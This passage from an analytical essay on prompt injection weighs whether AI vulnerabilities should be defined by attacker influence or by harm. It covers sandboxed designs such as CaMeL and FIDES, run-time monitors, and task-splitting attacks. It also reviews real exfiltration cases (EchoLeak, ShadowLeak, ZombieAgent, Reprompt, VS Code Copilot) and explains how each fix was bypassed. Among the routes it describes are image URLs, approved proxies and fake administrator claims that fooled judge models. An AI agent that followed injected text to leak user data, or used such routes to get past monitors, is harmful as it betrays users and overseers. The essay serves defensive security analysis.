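| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

All three models were reasoning before they answered, a setting that Anthropic calls thinking. Opus 5 resisted about 97% of the earlier attacker's attempts but only about 9% of the stronger attacker's. It went from looking safer than Fable 5.1 to looking much less safe. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to soften the influence criterion by calling a flaw fixed once attacks succeed less than, say, 3% of the time, because Opus 5 would have passed that test and then failed it badly without any change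 to the model.

Fable 5.1's figures include answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's software hands it any request in which a classifier detects possible hacking content. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack by the stronger Shade, whose successes all came from Opus 4.8's answers. This is encouraging evidence that training can protect models better than the 2025 results suggested. But the classifier may have diverted the hardest requests away from Fable 5.1. The earlier Shade was trained against older Claude models and run unchanged on newer ones. If the stronger version was too, it has not yet adapted to Fable 5.1.

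Anthropic describes these coding tests as deliberately generous to the attacker, who practises on the same scenarios used in the test. Real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up, and repeated failures may give them away. Attacks succeeded much less often in other tests. When Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its screen, Shade succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts. In 110 web browsing scenarios, a set of attacks first developed against an older model worked 2.64% of the time with no added safeguards, and never in "auto mode".

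Auto mode combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. If the classifier stops an agent from sending a confidential file, the test counts the attack as failed, even though the attacker's text had already steered the agent. Zero successful attacks is therefore good news under the harm criterion but much weaker evidence about influence. Gray Swan's benchmark has a similar limit. It covers theft, destruction and other serious actions, so it would not penalize an assistant that quietly chose supplier B because of an attacker's text.

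### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

Training and detection both depend on a model recognising an attack. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids that dependence by splitting the agent in two, as *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of the design, explains. For the purchasing assistant, it would work like this:

1. A planning model receives the employee's request but never sees a web page. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches both suppliers' pages, extracts the price and delivery time from each, compares them and places an order.
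2. A second, quarantined model reads the pages and returns the values that the program asks for. It cannot give instructions to the planning model.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It attaches a tag to every value, recording where the value came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags on the inputs and either allows or denies the call.

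The hidden text on B's page can include an instruction for the quarantined model to email the price list, but the program has no step that sends email, and the quarantined model's output can't add one. If the interpreter works correctly, B's page has no influence over which tools this program can call. This conclusion doesn't depend on a measured success rate, so it also holds against a stronger attacker.

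An attacker can still influence the values. Hidden text might cause the quarantined model to report a lower price than the page shows, and the program would then choose B. *CaMeLoT* notes that separating the two models does not by itself stop an attacker from corrupting the data in a correctly chosen tool call, which is why CaMeL adds tags and policies. These work well for something like an email address, since a policy can refuse any recipient whose address came from a web page. They work less well for the choice of supplier. Both suppliers' names come from the employee's request, so a policy that checked only where the name came from would allow the order. A stricter policy that refused any order affected by a supplier's page would refuse every order.

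*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents a related design called FIDES, which labels all data by secrecy and trustworthiness. In a basic version of this approach, an untrusted web page lowers the trust level of the whole conversation as soon as the agent reads it. The policy then blocks some of the tools the agent might need later, such as the purchasing assistant's ordering tool. FIDES reduces this blocking by putting such a page into a variable, a named container that the planning model can pass to a tool without seeing its contents. It does this only when showing the page would change the conversation's label, so harmless results stay visible to the model.

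When the agent needs to know something about the hidden text, FIDES can restrict the form of the answer. If the only permitted answers are "A" and "B", the text can't pass an instruction about email through the answer, although it may still determine which letter comes back. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that FIDES's policies are deterministic. The same labels always produce the same decision, however the attacker words the text.

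These designs can't do some tasks at all. For example, an employee might ask an agent to do whatever the landlord's latest email requires. The planning model would have to read the email to write the program, but reading it would open the model to influence from the landlord or anyone who can imitate the landlord. The designs also pose engineering problems. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python is a poor language for the plans because some of its features make it hard to analyse a program in advance and guarantee where information will flow.

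### From "it cannot be removed" to "it is not a vulnerability"

David C of the National Cyber Security Centre thinks it "very possible" that developers will never be able to mitigate prompt injection fully, as they can SQL injection. David C compares a language model to a confused deputy, a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead of waiting for a complete fix. CaMeL is consistent with this view. Its quarantined model is as easy to confuse as any other, but an attacker who confuses it can affect less.

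One might infer that influence over a model is a property of the technology and not a vulnerability. A report that outside text can sway the purchasing assistant would stay open permanently. It would also apply equally to every product in which a model reads outside text, so it wouldn't help a buyer choose between products or a security team decide what to repair first. Engineers who see hundreds of permanent entries in a list may stop reading it. On this view, the word "vulnerability" should be kept for flaws that someone can fully repair, such as the emailed price list.

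However, requiring a flaw to be repairable before it counts as a vulnerability has odd consequences. Suppose that no known repair stops a web page from making a certain agent send email, and that somebody invents one a year later. The agent would count as vulnerable only once the repair was invented, even though its code hadn't changed. The requirement would also exclude unfixable flaws that cause harm, as well as those that only give an attacker influence. If the company could stop the price list from leaking only by shutting the assistant down, the leak would be unfixable in the same sense, but the company would still want to know about it. So the lack of a feasible repair doesn't particularly support the harm criterion. The definitions from MITRE, OWASP and CERT/CC also don't require a repair to exist.

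People can also act on the label. David C accepts that prompt injection may be a permanent problem but still calls it a class of vulnerability, which the people responsible for a system have to manage as a residual risk. They can log failed tool calls, which may reveal an attacker who is still refining an attack, or decide against using a language model where the remaining risk is too high. The purchasing company could have a person compare the offers on large orders. Buyers can use the label too, because products differ widely in how often known attacks succeed, from 1.0% to 53% at fifteen attempts in Anthropic's comparison.

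SQL injection shows what can happen when developers plan for a flaw too late. Researchers described it in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them. David C fears that prompt injection will follow the same course. Unlike prompt injection, SQL injection had a complete fix that developers had failed to adopt. The lack of such a fix for prompt injection gives designers more reason to know about it before they build, since they can't count on patching it afterwards.

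The practical complaint does show that "attackers can influence this system" is too broad to be a useful report. A report could instead name the output that the attacker influences. A design like CaMeL can fix "B's page can make the assistant send email" even under the influence criterion, because the page no longer affects whether the assistant sends email. "B's page can tilt the choice of supplier in ways the buyer would not accept" would stay open, and the company would have to decide whether to rely on the assistant's choice despite the flaw.

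## Defining a vulnerability by harm

Under the harm criterion, the purchasing company needs to know whether B's page can cause an outcome that someone is entitled to protection from, not how far the page influences its assistant. To judge that, the company needs a list of such outcomes and a rule for how likely they are allowed to be.

### Forbidden sequences of events

Each run of the assistant produces a sequence of events, such as reading B's page, opening the price list and sending an email. Let *F* be the set of sequences that the company forbids, for example every sequence in which the assistant opens the price list and later emails its contents to an outsider. As before, *t* is the trusted input and *u* the untrusted input. The system has a flaw if, for at least one *u*,

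P( run is in *F* | *t*, *u* ) > θ

where θ is a threshold that the company states in advance.

Suppose the attacker's page makes the assistant leak the list in 30 of 100 runs, and θ is 1 in 10,000. This leak rate is far above θ, so the flaw exists. Once the email tool delivers only inside the company, the probability of a leak is zero for every page and the flaw is gone, even though the assistant still picks B in 55 of 100 runs instead of 40.

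The right threshold depends on how bad the outcome is and how often the system runs. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, a company that places 10,000 orders a year accepts up to about one leak a year if every page is hostile. That may be tolerable for a misdirected catalogue but not for bank details. A model that picks tokens at random will occasionally produce almost anything, so a threshold of zero is realistic only where ordinary software controls the outcome, as the email tool does.

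An assistant that accidentally leaks the list in 1 run out of 1,000, whatever the pages contain, would also exceed the threshold. To separate accidents from attacks, the company can also require that the attacker's page make a leak more likely than a harmless page does. Alpay and Alpay make this comparison.

### What one recorded run can prove

A log can prove that an assistant leaked information, but not that an attacker influenced the assistant. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives the general condition for a rule whose violations a log can prove. Whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone, and every violation must be complete after a finite number of steps. Schneider calls such rules safety properties. "Never email the price list to an outsider" is one, because nothing the assistant does after sending the email can undo the violation.

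If θ is zero, one such log is enough to prove the flaw. If θ is 1 in 10,000, one log proves only that a leak is possible. A leak on the first attempt is still strong evidence of a flaw, because a system within the threshold would have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking on that attempt. A leak that took 5,000 attempts is much weaker evidence, because a system exactly at the threshold would leak at least once in that many attempts about 39% of the time. A report should therefore say how many attempts the researcher made.

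### Monitors that stop a run

A run-time monitor is software that checks each step a system is about to take and stops the system if the step would break a rule. Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". It switches to the second when the program reads a file, and from then on it blocks any attempt to send a message. A monitor for the purchasing assistant could work the same way, with the price list as the file.

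Schneider proves that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties. A monitor observes only one run, up to the present moment, so it cannot detect whether B's page changed the assistant's choice. It can prevent such influence only by enforcing a stricter rule, such as "place no orders after reading a supplier's page", which would make the assistant useless.

There are also some harms that a monitor can't prevent. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. The monitor can't recall a payment once it has gone through, and if it blocks the payment, it may block one that would have been confirmed. Adding a deadline makes a violation visible in the log, but the monitor still can't stop the deadline from passing.

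Other rules depend on judgement. Ray considers an assistant that sends email and makes payments, much like the purchasing assistant. Software can check exactly whether payments to one recipient have passed a daily cap, but checking whether an email contains personal data requires interpreting it, so the monitor has to rely on a fallible judge, usually another model. In Ray's tests, one such monitor cut successful attacks from 4.7% of 949 runs to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and task completion fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A more permissive monitor blocked 12% of calls and left attacks at 3.2%, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

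An attacker may be able to influence the judge too. When Ray added a short claim that an administrator had already approved the action, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. A developer who relies on a model to judge which actions to block therefore still has to worry about attackers influencing that model.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

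Most organisations start *F* with the three kinds of harm in MITRE's definition of a vulnerability, known as the CIA triad: damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability. Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability* uses the same three. In the purchasing assistant example, emailing the price list breaches confidentiality, tampering with an order breaches integrity, and a page that makes the assistant hang so that nobody can order parts breaches availability.

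The tilt towards B is harder to classify. NIST's *Data Integrity*, a guide from the US standards institute, defines integrity as guarding against the improper modification or destruction of information. The hidden text alters no stored record and destroys nothing, but the assistant then creates a record, the order to B, which could be called improper because of how it came about. Security engineers also speak of system integrity, meaning that a system does its intended job free from unauthorised manipulation. In that sense the tilt violates integrity as soon as it happens, whether or not anyone loses money. Venafi, a security company, summarises the integrity violations in a NIST taxonomy of attacks on AI as "manipulating model outputs". If that were the test, any successful manipulation would be a harm, and the two criteria would hardly ever give different results.

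The formal definition rules out this reading because "The assistant ordered from B because of the hidden text" is not a sequence of events. The log looks the same whether or not the text changed the assistant's choice. A company that wants protection from tilted choices therefore has to forbid something that can be checked in a log, such as an order that costs over 5% more than the cheapest offer with the same delivery time. That rule would catch an attack that makes the company overpay, but it would miss one that steers the company between nearly equal offers. It would also block some sensible orders, such as paying more for B's parts because they last longer.

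The triad also does not clearly cover a jailbreak that produces harmful material for use elsewhere. According to Cisco, the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues lists three attacker objectives similar to the triad, with privacy replacing confidentiality, and adds misuse as a fourth for generative AI.

### The argument for judging by harm

The case for the harm criterion rests on four premises:

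1. Harm is what people need protection from, and influence matters only as a route to it.
2. A researcher can demonstrate harm with a record that the developer can check.
3. Developers can block harm even when they cannot remove influence.
4. Harm separates serious reports from trivial ones.

If all four hold, a developer should accept a report that shows a route to a harmful outcome and close the report once that route is blocked.

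Premise 3 has the most practical support. OpenAI argued in March 2026 that the most effective injections now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. Such an input is as hard to recognise as a lie, and screening software often lacks the context to do so. OpenAI therefore assumes that some manipulation will succeed and tries to design its agents to limit what it can achieve. It compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so separate software caps the refunds and flags likely phishing emails. OpenAI recommends building the same controls for an agent that a human in its position should have.

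OpenAI offers this as design advice, not as a definition of a vulnerability. An engineer who defines vulnerabilities by attacker influence could build the same refund cap and still keep the report open. The comparison with people also has limits. The Decoder, a technology news site, calls OpenAI's related comparison between prompt injection and online scams misleading. One difference is that a text that fools one copy of an agent will probably fool many, while a story that fools one worker may not fool the next. With a cap of £50 per customer, 1,000 false claims still cost £50,000, so the company also needs a cap on the total.

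### Harms that nobody listed

Premise 1 is about harm in general, but a developer can test only for the harms in *F*. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) argue in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that nobody can know the full set of harmful aims in advance, so every written safety specification is incomplete. A listed harm can also be badly described. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages works only if it covers every way of sending one, including ways deep in the system. For example, the purchasing assistant might reveal its prices in the address of a web page it requests, or in a delivery note to B.

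Mathematical proof solves only part of the problem. *Tether* (2026), a policy engine for monitoring agents, lets a user name a bad state and has a language model try to write a proof that no sequence of permitted actions reaches it. The proof checker Lean then verifies the result. A successful proof shows that the rules prevent the named state, but not that the user named every state that matters. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which also checks agents' tool use against written rules, gives the same warning about its own policy.

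The company could instead list the actions it permits and forbid all others, including those nobody thought of. This makes the assistant less flexible, and an attacker can still misuse the permitted order.

Dongol's method needs no list. It compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. A leak counts only if the reference agent doesn't have it. Suppose Dongol's calendar assistant, which answers anyone who requests a meeting, also holds a password reset code. If an injected request makes it send the code, the method catches the leak even though nobody wrote a rule about reset codes. But the method has the same limits as Dongol's result about removing tools, so it doesn't cover misdirected orders. It also compares runs that hold different secrets, so a single log is no longer enough for proof.

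The influence criterion also needs a list, of the influence that the user endorses. If the company leaves a harm off the list of harms, an attacker can cause it without breaking any rule, whereas forgetting to endorse something, such as a supplier's warranty terms, causes a false alarm. For a system that can do serious damage, a false alarm is usually better than a missed attack.

### The same output in two deployments

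Premise 4 fits how people already treat fallible software. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, point out that everyone expects a spam filter to miss the occasional email, so a report of one miss is nearly worthless, but a report of an easy, repeatable way past the filter is valuable.

Defining a vulnerability by harm is difficult because the seriousness of an output depends on how it is used. Suppose hidden text in an invoice can make a model write "approve". If an accountant reads the word as a suggestion and checks the invoice, the text does little harm. If payment software acts on it, the attacker gets the money. Under the harm criterion, the second deployment has a vulnerability and the first doesn't, although both use the same model and receive the same invoice. The model's developer, who may not know what its customers have built, can't tell which vulnerability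 reports are serious.

Distinguishing a weakness from a vulnerability helps here. The developer can record as a weakness that untrusted text sways the model's approvals, and each customer can work out whether this causes harm in its own product. That works only if the developer tells its customers about the weakness. A developer that rejects every report that doesn't demonstrate harm may never tell the customer with the payment software. The customer with the accountant also needs to know, because it might automate payments next year.

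### Harm that appears later or elsewhere

A reader can confirm harm from a single log only if the log records it. Pramod and colleagues describe a run in which an agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. Someone who stopped reading at message 20 would have seen a suspicious draft but no harm.

They define a "harm window" that opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the attacker's goal. A monitor gets credit only if it raises its first alarm inside the window. Earlier alarms interrupt legitimate work, and later ones can't undo harm such as leaked data. In their prompt injection transcripts, the median window was only two messages.

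The injection tests give the harm criterion some support. Monitors that judged the agent's actions distinguished harmful runs from harmless ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation scored 0.52. However, a model had simulated much of each transcript, and real attackers would try to make the harmful action look ordinary.

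When harm comes later, the developer can record more events, but only as far as its logs reach. An outsider might use the leaked price list in a negotiation six months later, and nobody at the company would see it. Under the triad, the leak itself counts as the harm, so a researcher doesn't have to show what the outsider did with the list. That is sensible, but the leak comes a step before the loss that people care about. A strict engineer could go back another step and count the attempt to email the list, even when the tool blocks it. The step before that is the hidden text's effect on the model, which is influence.

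### Harmless answers that add up to harm

Premise 3 assumes that there is some event to block. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, showed that an attacker can sometimes get what they want without one. Their attacker, itself a language model, wants the answer to a question that a larger model should not answer. It asks a series of innocuous questions instead and combines the replies. They measured success by how much more confident the attacker became in the right answer:

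leakage = *p*(after) × log( *p*(after) / *p*(before) )

If the attacker's confidence rises from 25% to 90%, the leakage is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.25), or about 1.15 with natural logarithms. On hazardous biology questions, asking innocuous questions produced an average leakage of 0.95 with one attacking model, compared with 0.43 for a jailbreak method, and triggered the safety filters less often. On chemistry questions, the advantage with the same model was smaller and not statistically significant.

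Glukhov and colleagues also worked out what a defence would need. If each answer leaks at most ε, then *k* answers leak at most *k*ε, plus a term for how far the answers depend on one another. A developer who wants to keep the total low over 100 questions must therefore allow very little leakage per answer. Their example defence randomly withholds answers, including from honest users. They prove that any defence that guarantees a limit on leakage also limits how useful the model can be.

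The pieces of a harmful output can also come from different systems. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tried to produce working programs with a deliberate security hole. Claude 3 Opus refused, and the weaker Llama 2 70B succeeded in at most about 3% of cases. When Opus wrote a secure program and Llama then edited it, the pair succeeded 43% of the time. Opus's log would contain only a request for secure code and the secure program it wrote.

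Newer models have the same problem when they act as agents. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested seven agents, including ones built on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Six of them refused between 88% and 96% of harmful tasks when given each task whole, but only 5.5% to 16.6% when the same tasks were split into pieces. The rate of full success rose from at most 2.8% to between 43% and 68%. Real attackers have also split up tasks. Anthropic reports that the people behind a 2025 espionage campaign gave Claude small, seemingly innocent tasks without the full context.

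The harm criterion is easier to apply to these agent attacks than to the question-and-answer ones. Kothamasu and colleagues judged most of their results by inspecting the system afterwards, for example checking whether a particular database row had appeared. A database monitor could make the same check, however the attacker split up the requests. The knowledge a user gains from a model's answers leaves no such trace, so the developer has to look for a pattern across conversations. *Magnet* (2026) does this by tracking the capabilities a user accumulates over separate sessions. An attacker can respond by spreading the questions over several accounts or several companies' models, so that no single developer sees enough of them.

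The harm criterion misses this kind of misuse, but so does the influence criterion. When a user asks an ordinary question and the model answers it correctly, nobody has made the model do anything its developer didn't intend. Under either criterion, a definition has to consider more than one system to cover such misuse.

### Three cases

Suppose hidden text in a CV lifts a job applicant from tenth place to second in a recruiter's ranking. The run's log contains no forbidden sequence, because honest applicants come second too. The recruiter could forbid shortlisting anyone who lacks a required licence. The definition would then catch hidden text that promotes an unqualified applicant, but not hidden text that moves a qualified one past an equally qualified rival, who is harmed and will never see the log. The recruiter could instead reject any file containing text that people can't see. That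 rule is easy to check and probably a good idea, but it blocks a means of influence and would apply even to hidden text that changed nobody's ranking.

A shopping assistant tilted towards one product may cause losses that are small and hard to prove. If it recommends an item that costs £2 more than an identical one in its search results, the loss is visible in a single log, and the developer can forbid it. If the products differ in quality or style, the developer can't write such a rule. Each buyer's loss may also be too small for anyone to report, though £2 on a million purchases is £2 million. The developer could treat a year of purchases as a single run and forbid losses above some total. But showing that the total had been exceeded would require an estimate of what buyers would have chosen without the tilt, and that takes the same kind of experiment as measuring influence.

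The harm criterion works best when a user persuades a chatbot to insult that same user. The user has broken the developer's rules, so this is a jailbreak, and a strict influence criterion counts it as a vulnerability. But the user asked for the insult and nobody else sees it, so it is hard to say who was entitled to protection, and a developer can reasonably close the report. The answer changes if text on a web page can make the chatbot insult anyone who opens the page, because those people didn't ask for it. It may also change if the same wording gets the chatbot to help with fraud. The developer should therefore try the method on a more serious request before closing the report, because the researcher may have chosen an insult as the safest way to show that the method works.

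## Do fixes that block the harm last?

Blocking a harmful consequence is enough to protect people only if the attacker can't cause the same harm another way. Four sets of fixes from 2025 and 2026 can test this because the researchers who found the flaws published how each attack worked and what got past the safeguards.

### Four sets of fixes

The flaws affected Microsoft 365 Copilot (an assistant for office work), Copilot Personal (its consumer counterpart), OpenAI's ChatGPT, and Copilot Chat (a coding agent in Microsoft's editor VS Code).

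| Flaw | What an attacker could get | Fixed | Next similar attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Anything Copilot had loaded, such as emails, files and chat history | May 2025 | SearchLeak, made public 13 months later |
| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT | Personal data from the user's inbox | Early August 2025 | ZombieAgent, reported about seven weeks later |
| Reprompt, Copilot Personal | The user's name, location and past conversations | January 2026 | CoSnitch, reported the month before the fix |
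| Three flaws in Copilot Chat, VS Code | Access tokens, local files, control of the computer | 2025 | A second route to the same leak, found in the same review |

An attacker only had to send an email to exploit EchoLeak (catalogued as CVE-2025-32711). Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains that when the user later asked Copilot about work, it could retrieve the email along with private material and follow the attacker's instructions. Copilot then put private data into the address of an image, and the user's browser sent the data out when it tried to load the image.

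Microsoft had several safeguards against this. A classifier screened incoming text for injections, but it missed instructions worded as if for the email's human reader. A filter removed links to outside sites, but it recognised only some link formats. The browser loaded images only from approved sites. That rule stopped the researchers who found the flaw from using their own server directly, so they routed the request through a Microsoft Teams service that was on the approved list and would fetch outside pages.

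Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, says the finders reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers that May, according to Information Security Buzz. In its guide to adopting AI tools, Microsoft mentions the updates but doesn't explain which of these gaps they closed.

A year later, *SearchLeak* (2026), a report by the security company Varonis, described an attack on the search function of Microsoft 365 Copilot that sent data out the same way as EchoLeak. The data left in the address of an image and passed through an approved Microsoft service, this time Bing's image search. Unlike EchoLeak, the attack required the victim to click a link. Another safeguard turned images in Copilot's answers into harmless text, but only once the answer was complete, after the browser had already requested the image.

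ShadowLeak affected Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that reads many sources and writes a report. According to *ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, one email could make the agent find an employee's name and address in the user's inbox and send them to the attacker. This appears to be the restructuring email that OpenAI says worked half the time, although Radware reports 100% success in repeated tests of its final method. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer could not block it on its own network.

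OpenAI then stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses, so the agent could no longer attach stolen data to one. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an attack that worked without altering addresses. The attacker supplied a set of fixed addresses, and the agent leaked the data through its choice of which ones to open. If the agent can choose freely among *n* addresses, each request conveys up to log₂(*n*) bits, so 32 addresses convey up to 5 bits per request, which is enough to identify a letter. Radware reported ZombieAgent 23 days after OpenAI marked ShadowLeak as resolved, and OpenAI took another 81 days to fix ZombieAgent.

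A second OpenAI rule failed in a similar way. Once ChatGPT had used a connected app such as Gmail, it could not use its long-term memory in the same chat. Radware found that it could still use memory first and then the app, so instructions planted in memory could direct the agent to the attacker's email.

Particle.news' *Radware's 'ZombieAgent' Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions* reports that OpenAI responded to ZombieAgent by letting ChatGPT open a link from an email only if the link is in a public index or the user supplied it. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* adds that OpenAI builds the index with its own web crawler. An address made up for one victim would normally not be in it. The post concludes that OpenAI has made these attacks more complex without solving the problem.

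Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack that began with a link to Copilot's real website. The link carried a prompt, which ran in the victim's logged-in session. Copilot removed sensitive data from its first web request but not from later ones, so the attacker only had to make it repeat the request. The attacker's server could then choose each new question based on the last answer.

Varonis reported Reprompt to Microsoft on 31 August 2025, according to BeyondMachines' *Reprompt*, and Microsoft patched it the following January. By then Varonis had also reported CoSnitch, another attack on the same product. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a link that, like Reprompt's, started a prompt and made Copilot send private data out in a web address. Microsoft fixed it on 18 August 2026, seven months after the Reprompt patch. Because Varonis had reported CoSnitch before that patch, it was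 a related flaw that stayed open, not a way round the patch. SearchLeak also started from a prompt in a link, but in the business product, which Reprompt had not affected.

The VS Code flaws let an attacker take over a programmer's agent through text in a public bug report. As GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains, the agent's web-fetching tool didn't need the user's approval to open trusted sites, but a faulty check could treat an attacker's address as trusted. The tester later found that a built-in browser tool could open outside sites with no approval at all. Either tool could leak a token that gives access to the user's GitHub account. Both now require the user's approval before opening an unfamiliar address.

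In the third flaw, the agent's file edits took effect before the user approved them. A changed settings file could start a program on the user's computer while the approval request was still on the screen. VS Code now prevents the agent from editing files outside the project folder.

None of these fixes stopped attackers from steering the model. ZombieAgent shows this for OpenAI's assistant, and the later Copilot attacks show it for Microsoft's. GitHub found that leading models from mid-2025 would follow malicious text in a tool's output, and it says VS Code can't control this.

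### Rules that held

Several of the rules worked as written. The list of approved image sites kept the finders of both EchoLeak and SearchLeak from using their own servers, and ChatGPT did stop altering addresses. But each attack used something the rule allowed. For a harm fix to last, its developer has to check whether anything still permitted could carry the same data.

Removing a capability leaves less to check. Even an attacker with full control of the model can't use VS Code's edit tool on files outside the project folder. But that restriction doesn't protect files inside the folder. GitHub notes that Johann Rehberger, an outside researcher, used a settings file there to switch off the approval step for the agent's tools. In response, GitHub required confirmation before the agent edits sensitive files such as settings.

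GitHub also recommends running the agent in a container (an isolated environment on the computer) or on a separate machine in the cloud. The agent can then run commands but can't reach the user's other files, whatever instructions the injected text contains. CaMeL's interpreter similarly limits which tools a web page can trigger. Isolation doesn't protect the project itself, because the agent needs access to it to work.

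OpenAI's Lockdown Mode goes further by limiting the outgoing requests that could carry data to an attacker. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that an injection could still affect the behaviour or accuracy of a response. If the limits cover every route by which data could reach an attacker, Lockdown Mode completely fixes data theft under the harm criterion, but not under the influence criterion.

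### Rules about which permissions to combine

A developer can avoid giving an agent a dangerous combination of permissions instead of repairing one leak at a time. Willison calls one such combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out. An attacker needs all three to steal data through an injection, so removing any one prevents the theft. In EchoLeak, Copilot had all three, since it could read company files, received email from strangers, and could send data out by making a browser load images.

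In October 2025 Meta published a broader version, the "Agents Rule of Two". It advises that in any one session an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It can access private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

If a task requires all three properties, Meta advises supervising the agent, such as through a person's approval or another reliable check. The third property includes changing something, so the Rule of Two covers deleted files and unauthorised payments, which the trifecta leaves out.

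The purchasing assistant has all three properties. Under the Rule of Two, the company could let it recommend a supplier and have an employee place the order, as long as the assistant also lost its email tool and any other way to send data out.

Both rules, like Schneider's rule against sending messages, work only if they cover every way data can leave, including through images and the agent's choice among fixed addresses. Counting permissions separately for each session can also miss instructions that an agent saved to memory in an earlier session.

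The rules are also much better at preventing leaks than at preventing bad decisions. A purchasing assistant with no private data would satisfy both rules, but B's page could still bias its orders.

### Asking the user to confirm

When a task needs all the permissions, developers often ask the user to approve risky steps. GitHub responded to both of its leaks this way, and OpenAI's Safe Url shows the user what information is about to be sent out.

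Each request for approval interrupts the user. GitHub considers it tedious to ask about every tool call, so VS Code lets the agent read files without asking. Someone who approves dozens of harmless requests a day may also stop reading them.

The user also has to be able to recognise the harm. ShadowLeak encoded the stolen data, so the address would have looked like random characters, and each of ZombieAgent's requests revealed only one character. Users would learn very little from seeing such an address, so it helps that Safe Url displays the information itself.

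Approval is also useless if it comes too late, as with VS Code's file edits, or if the attacker can change what the user approved. *Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) describes a tool that inspected a script before letting an agent run it, but another program on the same account could replace the script in between. The developer knew this but refused to require manual approval every time. Users ran scripts unattended, and the developer wrote that such a rule "would block the fleet rather than protect it".

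### How often fixes fail

The four cases show how a fix that blocks the harm can fail, but not how often. Radware and Varonis sell security products, so they have an incentive to publicise attacks that work. Researchers seldom write about fixes they failed to get past.

Li and colleagues collected a less selective sample of 1,359 flaws from 523 open-source applications built on "System One" models, which return a decision with a probability instead of free text. Developers tried to fix 1,089 of the flaws.

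| Result of the attempted fix | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked the reported attack | 755 | 69% |
| Left the attack possible only in badly configured software | 136 | 12% |
| Left the attack possible even in properly configured software | 198 | 18% |

The fixes in the last row most often tried to filter or restrict sensitive data. Many covered only certain kinds of password or certain routes by which data could leave. OpenAI's first fix for ShadowLeak had the same problem. Some developers left a gap on purpose. One kept a faulty threshold in a security check because correcting it might have blocked legitimate work.

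These figures are weak evidence of how long a fix lasts. The first System One model came out on 15 September 2026 and data collection ended on 26 November, so attackers had at most about ten weeks to get around any of the 755 successful fixes. Li and colleagues also judged the fixes from reports, code changes and discussions, without mounting new attacks. Most of the flaws were ordinary programming errors, such as missing access checks. Only 35 were mainly failures to stop untrusted text from being treated as instructions or evidence.

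Ordinary software has a longer record of incomplete fixes. Google's Project Zero team studies "zero-days", flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists. Of 24 zero-days that defenders detected in 2020, the team judged 6 closely related to flaws that were already public. In the first half of 2022, at least 9 of 18 were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. In some of those cases, the vendor had closed the path shown in the original report but left the underlying error in place, and attackers reached it by another path.

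These counts are also a biased sample, because they include only attacks that succeeded. They show that many exploited flaws were variants of flaws that had already been patched, but not what share of patches fail. If vendors issued thousands of patches in the same period, nine variants would be a low failure rate.

The precedent still supports fixing a cause instead of a single path. Nobody knows how to remove the deepest cause of prompt injection completely, but a fix that blocks the harm can still address more than the reported path. For example, developers can use ordinary code to stop an agent from sending data to any address a stranger chose. Attaching data to the address is only one form of that problem. OpenAI's first fix dealt with that form, and its later fix came closer to addressing the broader problem.

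### A model of testing and repair

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out when repeated testing and repair gives enough protection. In round *t*, let *X*ₜ be the set of active attacks, meaning those that the system's current design makes possible, and let *D*ₜ be the set that its defences cover. The residual set is what remains:

*V*ₜ = *X*ₜ \ *D*ₜ

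Under the model, a defender can count an attack as covered once it no longer produces a specified harmful outcome. Every attack can then count as covered while attackers still have plenty of influence.

Suppose first that the set of active attacks is finite and doesn't change. The defences will eventually cover all of it if three conditions hold:

1. In every round, testers have at least some fixed probability ε of finding each attack that is still open.
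2. Developers repair every attack that testers find before the next round.
3. Later updates never undo an earlier repair.

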